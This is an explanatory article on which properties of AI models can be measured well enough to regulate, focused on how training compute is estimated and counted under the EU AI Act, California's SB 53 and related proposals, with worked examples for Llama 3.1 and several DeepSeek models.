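# Which properties of AI systems can be measured well enough to regulate

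## What a regulator can observe, and what a rule needs from a measure

Laws on artificial intelligence increasingly impose duties on the developers of some AI models but not others, such as notifying an authority, running safety tests or protecting the model against theft. To identify these models, a law has to name a property that people can establish as a fact, and legislators have mostly chosen the amount of computation used in training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Legislators could also use the model's size, its training data, the methods behind it, its test results, the number of its users or the finances of the company that built it. These facts arise at different stages, from the purchase of chips to the public's use of the model, and different parties hold them.

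### From chips to users

A model like those behind today's chatbots is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in a structure called the architecture. To train the model, the developer runs examples through it, and a training algorithm computes the error in the output and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this process takes, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on two numbers with a fractional part.

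FLOP per second is a different quantity, the speed of a chip. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that an Nvidia A100 chip, running at its top speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second, performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. At that speed, ten thousand of these chips would cross the EU's threshold in a little over five weeks, though in practice they run slower.

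Chips are the easiest thing in the sequence to observe. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that officials can identify, count and track hardware because it is a physical good with several bottlenecks in its supply chain, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy. Sellers, data-centre operators and the cloud companies that rent chips out by the hour hold the records. Both the chips and the records exist before the model does. However, a chip count measures only capacity. The same data centre can be used to train one large model, train dozens of small ones or answer users' questions.

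Before training, the developer gathers data: web pages, licensed archives, its own users' conversations, text that it pays people to write, and synthetic data generated by other models. Staff filter the material and remove duplicates. The developer holds the record of this data, and licensors and data-labelling firms hold parts of it. The developer also chooses the algorithms, meaning the architecture and the training method, which are contained in its code. The data and algorithms exist before the model does, but outsiders seldom see either. From the architecture and the quantity of data, the developer can estimate the training compute before training starts, and it has good reason to because millions of dollars are at stake. The AI Act relies on this. According to its recitals, providers allocate compute in advance and so can know whether they will cross the compute threshold.

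Pre-training, the first large run on general data, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts. The run leaves traces in the developer's logs, the electricity meter and, if the developer rents its chips, the cloud company's bill. It produces a "base model", whose parameters anyone with access can count.

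In post-training, developers make the base model useful by fine-tuning it on narrower data and applying reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. They may also use distillation, in which a "student" model trains on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Post-training is harder to observe than pre-training because it happens in many small rounds, other companies may add their own, and the amount of compute is a poor guide to the effect. Heim and Koessler reported in 2024 that fine-tuning usually took about 1% of pre-training compute, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. Yet post-training could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that gains have since come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time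 of use, so those percentages are probably a poor guide to current models. Distillation is even harder to observe, because it can add very little to the student's compute total and whoever runs the teacher holds part of the evidence. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one.

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, either with a standard set of questions (a benchmark) or through experts who probe it for dangerous abilities and flaws (red-teaming). The developer holds the results and largely decides who else may run tests. Until training is under way there is nothing to test, so a regulator could have only a forecast of the results, and Heim and Koessler consider such forecasts highly unreliable.

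For release, the developer or another company wraps the model in software such as a chat interface, content filters and connections to outside tools. If that software lets the model plan and act over many steps, for example by browsing the web or running code, the result is an agent. The product people use therefore differs from the trained model. GPT-5 is a model, for example, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference, and for a popular model it can consume far more computation in total than training did. Use also generates information about user numbers, revenue and incidents. The company that serves the model has this information, but if it has published the weights for download, nobody has the full record. A model that a company runs only in-house may leave no public trace at all.

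*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures how much of this information reaches the public. It scored 13 companies on 100 items: 34 about the resources behind a model, 30 about the model and its release, and 36 about its use. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, and companies were most opaque about training data, training compute and what happens after release. The score fell partly because 55 of the items were new and the researchers tightened others, but some companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs gave a training compute of 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024 and no figure in 2025, leaving the public without a number that a developer can easily know.

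### What makes a measure usable

Legislatures can rarely measure the harm they want to prevent. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, describes a threshold as a compromise between the "theoretical constructs" that ought to attract scrutiny and what people can measure in practice. Other fields make the same compromise, though some can measure the hazard more directly. US law limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million, and a laboratory test for lead measures something very close to the hazard itself. US law also treats banks with $250 billion or more in assets as systemically important, although size is only one of the things that make a bank's failure dangerous. Training compute is much more like bank size than lead content, because it is only one of the factors that affect how dangerous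 an AI system is.

Heim and Koessler connect compute to risk in three steps. More compute lowers a model's loss, the error in its predictions, along fairly regular curves that researchers call scaling laws. Lower loss tends to bring more capability, though unevenly. Early versions of the language model GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic until performance jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. More capability tends to bring more risk, but how much depends on who wants to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself. The uncertainty compounds across the steps. If, for illustration, each step were a correlation of 0.8 and compute affected risk only through these steps, compute and risk would correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5.

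Tracking risk is only one test, and a measure that does moderately well on it may still be the best available. Heim and Koessler attribute six useful features to training compute: it tracks risk, is easy to measure, is hard to circumvent, can be measured before development and deployment, can be verified by outsiders, and rises with the developer's costs. The Institute for Law & AI's list is nearly the same. Bommasani and colleagues stress when a quantity becomes known, how hard it is to measure, and whether an outsider can measure it. One can combine these lists into six tests for any candidate measure.

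A measure needs a definition clear enough that two competent people counting the same thing get the same number. Compute comes close, although the industry has no agreed standard for counting it. The developer should also be able to know the value in advance. A duty about handling training data does little good if the developer learns only after release that the duty applied.

An outsider should be able to check the figure. Bommasani and colleagues, citing earlier AI policy in New York, warn that when companies decide for themselves whether a rule covers them, many may conclude that it does not. Compute can be checked in principle, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the existing regimes it examines still rely on developers' self-reported figures.

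The fourth test is whether a developer can change the measurement without making the model less capable. With a given algorithm, a developer who cuts training compute to avoid a rule gets a worse model. A benchmark score is easier to manipulate, because a developer can train a model to do badly on the benchmark while keeping the ability it measures. Parameter count falls between the two, since engineers can prune many parameters from a finished model with little loss in performance.

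The remaining tests are whether a measure correlates with risk and whether it is cheap to apply. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that imperfect proxies are often easier to administer and more predictable for companies, which helps explain why thresholds of computing power, revenue and spending are so common. The "cost-tracking" on Heim and Koessler's list is a separate feature, which concerns who bears the burden. They estimated in 2024 that 10²⁶ operations cost about $70 million in rented chips and 10²⁵ about $7 million, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms.

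Heim and Koessler also offer what they call a first-pass ranking of rival measures. Part of it runs as follows.

| Measure | Tracks risk | Easy to measure | Hard to circumvent | Known before training | Outsiders can verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and training algorithm | Low | Low | Low to medium | Yes | Medium |
| Number of parameters | Low to medium | High | Medium | Yes | High |
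| Training data (how much and how good) | Medium | Medium | Medium to high | Yes | Medium to high |
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes | High |
| Capability evaluations | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No | Medium |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No | Medium |
| Harm | High | Low | Medium | No | Medium |

Two researchers made these judgements in 2024, and a few look generous. The rating for verifying training data is hard to reconcile with the remark by Bommasani and colleagues that outsiders may be entirely unable to observe how much data was used. The "high" rating for compute describes what cloud companies could confirm, which is more than anyone routinely confirms now. Still, the broad pattern seems sound: the measures closest to harm tend to become available late.

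### One measure, three uses

A rule can use a measure as a trigger that determines who must comply, as a figure that developers must disclose, or as a limit on an activity. Training compute can serve all three purposes, and rules and proposals have used the same threshold in different ways. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists the thresholds in proposals for international agreements on AI. Al Ramiah and colleagues would prohibit training above 10²⁵ FLOP. The proposals of Miotti and of Aguirre would require licensing or monitoring from 10²⁵ FLOP and prohibit training only above 10²⁷. Under the AI Act, the 10²⁵ threshold creates a presumption that the developer may rebut.

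A developer might estimate its model's training compute at 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with an honest margin of error of 30% either way. That uncertainty is tolerable if the threshold is a trigger. If the rule catches the model by mistake, the developer has to do some notification and testing and can argue that the rule shouldn't apply. If the rule misses the model, a larger one will probably follow soon, since Heim and Koessler put the growth of training compute at about fourfold a year, which makes a 30% error equal to little more than two months of growth. Developers are also tempted to stay below the threshold on paper by splitting a run, outsourcing part of it or finding what *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* calls "creative ways" to do the accounts. Doing so spares them the duties that apply above the threshold, so the heavier those duties are, the more precise and checkable the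 figure has to be.

If a rule requires disclosure but sets no threshold, a 30% discrepancy hardly matters to a reader comparing models that differ tenfold. It matters much more that developers report the same quantity. Wan and colleagues ask separately for the compute used in the final training run and for the total including experiments, and a developer free to choose would presumably publish whichever figure looked better. It is easier to publish nothing, or something vague, and cite trade secrets. Many rules combine disclosure with a threshold. For example, a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report to the government if they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations.

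Under a limit, the same 30% determines whether the training run is lawful, so the rule has to specify how to count and who gets the benefit of the doubt. A limit also changes the incentive to cheat, because a developer that complies gives up the model, while one that cheats gains the full value of a model its competitors may not build. It might hide the run, move it to a country outside the agreement, or use methods the cap does not count, such as better algorithms, distillation or more computation at inference. Scher's proposal, the strictest in the table, would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and cap post-training separately at 10²³ FLOP, which would close one of these routes.

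Heim and Koessler conclude from the trade-off that the cruder a proxy is, the lighter and more reversible the duties based on it should be. They would use compute as an "initial filter" and rely on evaluations and risk assessments to decide which safeguards a model needs. By that reasoning, a hard cap on compute is the most difficult of the three uses to defend. The best argument for a cap is that evaluations require an existing model, so a government that believes the model itself would be dangerous has to act on something it can observe before the model is built.

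### What the count leaves out

Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, object that a compute threshold not only approximates risk but also influences what officials regard as a risk. They argue that because port inspectors and data-centre auditors can readily check compute, policy drifts towards systems that use a lot of it, and officials overlook intent, military doctrine and the setting in which people use a system. For example, Ukraine's armed forces run models with only millions of parameters on devices each roughly 14 times less powerful than a leading data-centre chip. Another model, trained on a data set of Chinese origin, identifies radar and missile components on US and allied destroyers. A compute threshold set for large language models would miss systems like these and may well catch large models with no link to weapons. Gupta and Reddie also raise a political problem: when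 compliance depends on assets that a few firms control, those firms gain influence over what counts as a risk.

The examples are fair, but they mainly count against a government that measures only compute. Heim and Koessler themselves argue that most AI requirements should not depend on training compute, and that rules for particular applications should address risks that come from the context of use. A targeting system on a drone belongs under weapons law however much compute was used to train it. The point about drift is harder to answer because it concerns institutional habits, and a sensible clause elsewhere in the statute may not change what an agency hires people to look at.

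Gupta and Reddie would define weaponisation by intent and demonstrated capability, and test for it with live benchmarks. This would measure something closer to the harm but lose the early warning that compute provides. The AI Act is meant to keep both advantages. Its annex allows the European Commission to weigh criteria other than compute, such as capability tests and user numbers, and a scientific panel can alert the Commission to a dangerous model even if it falls below every numerical threshold.

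## Counting the operations in a training run

Engineers usually estimate the number of operations in a large training run rather than counting them. They calculate it either from the model's design and the amount of data or from the number of chips and how long they ran. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which set out how the Commission interprets the AI Act, allow both methods. Both involve multiplying a few numbers, and most of the difficulty is in choosing the right ones.

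### From parameters and data

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. When a token passes through the model, each parameter typically takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so this "forward pass" costs about 2 FLOP per parameter. The training algorithm then works backwards through the model's layers. At each layer it computes how the error depends on the layer's parameters, so that it can adjust them, and how the error depends on the layer's inputs, so that it can continue to the layer before. Each of these computations costs another 2 FLOP per parameter. The "backward pass" therefore costs 4 FLOP, and the two passes together cost 6:

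training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

If a developer freezes some parameters, so that training leaves them unchanged, each one requires 4 FLOP per token instead of 6, because the algorithm skips the computation that would have adjusted it. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) mention this special case in *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre.

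Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a good test case because the company published nearly all the inputs. According to Meta's paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the model has 405 billion parameters and Meta pre-trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta gives the same total, which is almost four times the EU's threshold.

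"Training tokens" means tokens processed, and a developer may run the same data through the model many times. In one of the Commission's worked examples, a developer trained a model with 2.6 billion parameters on a data set of 61 billion tokens, going through the data 164 times. The correct input is therefore about 10 trillion tokens. Entering the size of the data set instead would give a result 164 times too low. Only a check against the chip-hours would reveal the error, because 61 billion tokens is an ordinary amount for a model of that size.

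The formula also leaves out much of the computation for attention, the step in which the model relates each token to others in the same text. This computation grows with the length of the text, but Meta did most of Llama's training on sequences of about 8,000 tokens and only about 5% on sequences of 131,000. Erben and colleagues made a detailed count that includes attention and got 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 7% more than the short formula gives. They consider the short formula good enough in most cases, but would switch to a fuller one if developers began to train mainly on sequences above 100,000 tokens.

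The Commission's safeguard for long texts appears to be worded wrongly. A footnote restricts the formula to models whose parameter count is well above one-twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. For an input of a million tokens, that is about 83,000 parameters, so every modern language model passes. The paper that the Commission cites for the formula, by Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, instead compares the input length with the model's width, which is how many numbers represent one token inside the model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model with a width of 7,168. That model would pass the width test at the 4,000-token sequences used at the start of its training and fail at the million-token sequences used at the end, although its form of attention needs less computation, which makes the real error smaller than the test implies.

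### From chips and hours

The other method requires no knowledge of the model's design:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the maximum on the manufacturer's data sheet, and utilisation is the share of it that the run achieves. Chips fall well short of the maximum because they wait for data from memory or other chips, and because some calculations cannot start until others have finished. Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents the methods of a research group that tracks AI models, gives 30% to 50% for large runs. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer can apply the formula to each period and add the results.

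For Llama, the model card on Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* page gives 30.84 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which already combines the number of chips with the time. Nvidia lists the H100's peak speed as 989 trillion FLOP per second in BF16, the 16-bit number format against which Meta measured its utilisation. Meta reports 38% to 43%, depending on the stage of training. At 40%, the calculation is:

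30.84 million × 3,600 × 989 trillion × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The hours are plausible, since Meta used up to 16,384 chips, and that many would take about 78 days to accumulate them. The model card also lists 39.3 million hours for all three Llama 3.1 models together, and using that figure by mistake would raise the result to 5.6 × 10²⁵.

The chip-based estimate is about 16% higher than the parameter-based one. Part of the gap is attention, which Meta's utilisation figures probably include. Another part is lost time, because the utilisation figures measure speed while training is running, but the hours presumably include interruptions. Meta had 466 interruptions in one 54-day period and reports an effective training time "higher than 90%". If it lost a full 10%, the chip-based estimate falls to 3.95 × 10²⁵, within 3% of the detailed count. The loss may have been smaller, since Erben and colleagues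 cite an estimate that chip failures reduced Llama's utilisation by only about 1%. In that case, post-training may explain some of the remaining gap, because the model card gives the total training time, while the 15.6 trillion tokens cover only pre-training.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the methods are not independent. Engineers calculate utilisation by dividing the operations the model needs, which they work out from its design, by the operations the chips could have done at peak speed. A developer that multiplies its chip-hours by its own utilisation figure is therefore partly reusing its parameter-based estimate. The comparison still tests whether the token count and the chip-hours are consistent.

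A more useful check is to calculate the utilisation from the other figures instead of relying on the reported one. Llama's chips could have performed 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP at peak speed, and 3.8 × 10²⁵ is 35% of that, well within the usual range. A result far outside that range means at least one of the inputs is wrong.

### Models that use only some of their parameters

Llama is a "dense" model, which uses every parameter to process every token. Many newer models have a mixture-of-experts design, which contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion for each token, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The table applies the short formula to Llama and three DeepSeek models, using the parameter and token counts that Meta and DeepSeek published.

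| Model | Active parameters | All parameters | Tokens | FLOP, counting active | FLOP, counting all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 6.0 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 284 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 5.5 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 1.6 trillion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.2 × 10²⁶ |

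Counting total parameters puts all three DeepSeek models above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, while counting only active parameters puts them below it. The active count is the right one, because an expert that does not receive a token does no arithmetic on it. The chip records confirm this for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek reports 2.664 million hours of pre-training on the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same peak speed for this kind of arithmetic. Even at the chip's maximum speed in 8-bit arithmetic, those hours allow only 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. To reach the 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP given by the total count, the chips would have had to run at more than three times their maximum speed.

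Other estimates for DeepSeek-V3 are close to the lower figure. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by the company's engineers, gives 250 billion FLOP per token, or 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for all of pre-training. That is 13% above the result of the short formula, probably because of attention, which accounts for a larger share of the operations in a model with few active parameters. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) gives 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, based on general scaling formulas.

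The Commission's guidelines define the parameter term as the "total number of model parameters", which is correct only because they offer the formula for "some dense" models. Carelessly applying that definition to other models gives the wrong answer. For those, the developer should multiply the number of passes by the operations in each pass, which amounts to counting active parameters. Erben and colleagues say this explicitly, and *UberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, already uses active parameters for its mixture-of-experts models. A drafter who puts the formula in a rule would do better to write "parameters active for each token". Even then, there may be more than one number. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) lists the model's active parameters as "8B/16B", so the estimate could double depending on which figure applies to which tokens.

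DeepSeek-V4-Pro is hard to classify because its estimate of 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations is 3% below the threshold, and the short formula can easily be wrong by more than that. If the full count exceeded the formula by 13%, as it did for DeepSeek-V3, the total would be about 1.1 × 10²⁵. DeepSeek also trained separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other fields and then combined their abilities in the final model, so the total also depends on which of these runs are counted.

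### The 30% margin

The Commission lets developers use any method as long as the result is, in their "best judgement", accurate to within 30% of the figure they report, and it expects them to document the method, the assumptions and the uncertainty. The margin makes no difference for Llama, since both estimates are far above the threshold and within 30% of each other. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, if the reported figure were 9.7 × 10²⁴, the true value could be anywhere from 6.8 × 10²⁴ to 1.26 × 10²⁵. The Commission's annex on training compute has no rule for a range that straddles the threshold, so presumably the developer's central estimate determines whether the model counts as above it.

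An error in the assumed utilisation can use up the whole margin. In another of the Commission's examples, a developer trained an image model for 200,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips. The Commission assumes 50% utilisation and gets about 10²³ FLOP, the threshold above which it generally treats a model that can generate language, images or video as general-purpose. At 30%, which is just as ordinary, the same hours give 6.5 × 10²² FLOP and the model falls below the threshold. An outsider who knows the hours and assumes 40% will be wrong by at most 25% if the true figure is within Epoch AI's range, but by as much as 50% at the ends of the wider range that Erben and colleagues give. The developer has less excuse for guessing because it can measure its own utilisation.

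The utilisation figure used to estimate operations has to measure how much of the chip's maximum arithmetic is actually performed. Standard monitoring software reports a "GPU utilisation" (a GPU is the type of chip most developers train on) that means the share of time in which the chip is doing any work at all. That can be close to 100% while the chip performs a third of the arithmetic it is capable of. The Commission's formula also uses the words "GPU utilisation", so a developer that copied the number from its monitoring screen could report two or three times the true number of operations. A reported utilisation above 60% in a large language-model run is worth questioning.

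### Number formats and repeated work

Chips work faster on less precise numbers, and halving the number of bits roughly doubles the speed. Nvidia lists the H100 at 989 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit BF16 and 1,979 trillion in 8-bit FP8. The Commission and Epoch AI both count every operation equally, whatever its precision. Erben and colleagues justify this on the grounds that, at the same number of operations, a model trained with 32-bit numbers performs only marginally better than one trained with 16-bit numbers. Under this counting method, a developer that moves from 16-bit to 8-bit training can double its training compute without using more chips or time.

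The number format does not affect the parameter-based formula, but a chip-based estimate that uses the wrong peak speed will be off by a factor of two. For example, DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 with a mixture of 8-bit and more precise arithmetic. Assuming 40% of the 8-bit peak gives 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while 40% of the 16-bit peak gives 3.8 × 10²⁴, which is close to the engineers' own count. If a developer runs different formats on the same chips and cannot separate them, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak speed of the smallest format, which tends to overestimate the total. The uncertainty can be larger for older models, such as the medical language model MedBERT, where missing details about precision and chip settings could change Epoch AI's estimate fourfold.

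Differences in how operations are counted can also cause an error of a factor of two. Some papers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, whereas chip makers count them as two. Epoch AI converts the papers' figures before recording them. If two estimates differ by a factor of almost exactly two, the number format and the counting convention are the first things to check.

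Operations are harder to count when the arithmetic hardly resembles ordinary floating-point work. BitNet, an experimental design, stores each parameter in a single bit and replaces most multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the formula could fall as low as 0.16 for such a model, but they derive that number from the energy each operation uses. The Commission counts all operations equally, however much energy they use, so its method does not produce this 38-fold reduction.

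Developers often save memory by discarding some intermediate results from the forward pass and recomputing them for the backward pass. Repeating the entire forward pass would add 2 FLOP per parameter per token, raising the total from 6 to 8. The Commission sensibly excludes recomputation, which doesn't add to what the model learns. The parameter-based formula also leaves it out, as does a chip-based estimate that uses Meta's measure of utilisation, which counts only the operations the model needs. An estimate from the chips' own activity counters includes it and can be a third too high. Recomputation and attention can both make a chip-based estimate higher than the parameter-based one. A developer can tell them apart by checking whether its software recomputes anything and how long its training sequences are, because the gap due to attention grows with sequence length. Meta avoided recomputation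 for Llama's 8,000-token sequences, while *DeepSeek-V4* describes software that applies it selectively.

### When the developer publishes little

Many companies release neither parameter counts nor chip-hours, so outsiders have to estimate both. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page describes a public database of more than 3,700 models. Epoch's researchers enter the developer's own compute figure when there is one. Otherwise they prefer to count operations from the model's design, because a chip-based estimate usually requires a guess about utilisation. For ImageGPT, a 2020 image model, they had only OpenAI's remark that training took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on a single Nvidia V100 chip. They assumed 16-bit numbers and 30% utilisation, which gave 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

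If even the hardware is unknown, Epoch AI can estimate training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve of score against compute, using models whose training compute is known. It then reads off the compute that would normally produce the scores of the model being estimated. A developer with better algorithms or data gets higher scores from the same compute, so this method will overestimate that developer's training run. Epoch AI reduces the problem by comparing only models of similar efficiency, but this requires a judgement about a company that has disclosed very little.

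Epoch AI grades its estimates by the size of the range that has a 90% chance of containing the true value. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "likely" a factor of 10 and "speculative" a factor of about 31. An estimate is graded "confident" if, for example, utilisation is the only unknown. The figure for GPT-4 is "speculative" because it depends on second-hand reports about the chips and the length of the run. For xAI's Grok 4, Epoch AI relied largely on public statements that it calls "often vague".

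These ranges are far wider than the Commission's 30%, so an estimate settles whether a model is above a threshold only when it is far from that threshold. A confident estimate must be at least about 3 × 10²⁵ operations for its whole range to lie above the EU's threshold, and a speculative one at least about 3 × 10²⁶.

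## Deciding which computation belongs in the total

Both methods of estimating training compute require first deciding which operations to count. Developing a model can involve experiments, a main training run, several rounds of post-training and generating data with other models, all of which use computation. The AI Act applies its 10²⁵ threshold to "cumulative" compute. According to a recital, this includes activities meant to improve the model's capabilities before deployment. The recital lists pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples, but the list is not exhaustive.

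The European Commission's guidelines count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with a list of exceptions. California's 2025 law on frontier models, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), instead names stages of training. The total "shall include" the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, leaves out work that does not end up in the final model. Erben and colleagues propose counting a technique's compute if the technique directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state.

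### Experiments and reinforcement learning

Developers learn from failed and experimental runs, which is the main reason to count them. Counting them would also stop a company from leaving a useful run out of the total by labelling it research. But a lesson from one experiment may improve every later model, and there is no sound way to divide the experiment's compute among them. A competitor who reads about the result also gets the same benefit without running the experiment. The Commission's guidelines exclude compute that helps "only through lessons learnt by humans", but they count an abandoned run if the developer starts the final model from its weights. The Frontier Model Forum excludes discarded branches, and SB 53 refers to the "original training run", which presumably leaves out experiments too. The Commission also excludes evaluations and red-teaming, so a developer can test a model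 thoroughly without pushing it over the threshold.

Reinforcement learning belongs in the total, but much of its computation may go into generating and scoring answers rather than learning from them. Erben and colleagues cite AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to choose each move and 10¹¹ FLOP to train on it, so counting only the training step would have captured about 0.2% of the total. They count both because the games reflected the program's skill at the time and would have been much less useful for training a different program.

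The Commission's general rule leads to the same result at the 10²⁵ threshold. For the lower, general-purpose threshold of 10²³, the Commission counts only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". A developer could argue that compute used to generate answers does not qualify.

The Commission also excludes from the total the compute used to train reward models, which are separate models that score the answers. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, written with policy staff at Google DeepMind, criticises this kind of omission. OpenAI's researchers credited reward models and a "universal verifier" for their system's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

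Even a complete count gives each operation the same weight, however much it contributes to capability. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which was probably made by training GPT-4o further in reasoning. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50% to 95% on a set of hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI guesses that the extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Part of the gain came from letting o1-high reason for longer when answering, so the comparison overstates the effect of training alone. A total that gave reinforcement learning more weight might track capability better, but nobody knows what the weights should be, and a regulator would have to defend them in court.

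Counting post-training compute matters more as reinforcement learning grows. For DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, Erben and colleagues put post-training at about 20% of the compute budget, far above the 1% that was once usual for fine-tuning. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that compute for reasoning training had been growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. Even tenfold every five months is about 250-fold a year, which is possible only from a small base. Growth has to slow once reasoning training takes up a large share of the budget, but by then a count limited to pre-training would miss much of the total.

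### Data and models made by other models

Generating synthetic data can account for a substantial share of the computation used to develop a model. Epoch AI estimates that it took about 25% of the pre-training compute budget for Microsoft's phi-4, which used an unusually large amount of such data. The argument for counting this computation is that the developer used it to obtain better training material. The argument against is that the data set can be reused for other models, and that a company paying people to write the same text would add nothing to its total. Erben and colleagues accept the argument against and exclude the computation used to generate synthetic data that other models could use.

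The Commission counts the computation used to generate synthetic data unless the data is publicly accessible. This includes discarded samples, so if a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the computation for all 100 counts. If the generating model is the same size as the one being trained, generating a token takes about a third as much computation as training on it, so generating the 100 samples takes more than three times as much computation as training on the 10.

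The exception for public data is reasonable because developers who collect text from the web often cannot tell which of it a model wrote. But as worded, it also seems to cover data that the developer generated and published itself. A drafter could fix this by limiting the exception to data that other people generated. SB 53 does not mention synthetic data, and its list of stages is not exhaustive, so a court would have to decide whether the computing power used to generate the data counts as computing power used to train the model.

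Distillation raises a similar question on a larger scale, because the teacher model may have taken far more compute to train than the student. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the teacher's training compute. Counting only the student's training compute will lead to underestimating such a model's capabilities.

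Counting the teacher's training has problems too. A company that distilled ten small models from one large one would count the large run ten times, and even a weak student's total would include all of its teacher's training. If the teacher belongs to another company, the student's developer may not know the figure. The Commission excludes the teacher's training, even when both models belong to the same company. The computation the teacher uses to produce private training material for the student should still count under the general rule.

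A student model can nevertheless fall under the AI Act because of its teacher. The Commission treats anything a provider develops "downstream" of a large pre-training run as the same model, and names distillation among the techniques that make models hard to separate. The law firm commentary *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) concludes that smaller variants of general-purpose models also count as general-purpose models. By the same logic, a company's own distilled model would probably share its teacher's systemic-risk status, but one that a different company distils would not unless the Commission designates it individually.

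Merging combines models by averaging or otherwise mixing their weights. Because the final parameters come from every original model, the Commission counts the computation used to train all of them. Merging two models trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP each would therefore give a total of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold. Erben and colleagues object that the merged model's capabilities do not rise in proportion to this total, and that counting this way may discourage a useful technique. The Frontier Model Forum would count all the original models if the developer trains the combination further, but would count models separately if they only work together, such as a chat model and its safety filter.

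Under the Commission's rules, a developer that merges two specialist models has to count the computation used to train both, but if it distils them into a third model, it counts neither. This difference could determine whether a model as close to the threshold as DeepSeek-V4-Pro exceeds it.

### Later versions and changes by other companies

Developers update their models for months after release. If the count restarted at zero with each version, a developer could divide a large training effort into small updates that each stay below a threshold. The Commission prevents this by treating all versions from one pre-training run as a single model and telling providers to monitor the total throughout the model's life. That seems to go further than the recital, which refers to activities "prior to deployment". The guidelines do not explain how to treat parallel versions. If a company makes a coding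 version and a medical version from the same base, the work on one contributes nothing to the other, so it makes sense to give each version its own total.

SB 53 also adds the computation used for later modifications to that of the original run, and it requires developers to publish a new transparency report when they deploy a substantially modified model. The Frontier Model Forum would let developers report only the best version in a period such as six months, because assessing every version is expensive. But the best version overall may not be the most dangerous. A version fine-tuned for biology could score worse on general tests and still be more useful to someone making a weapon.

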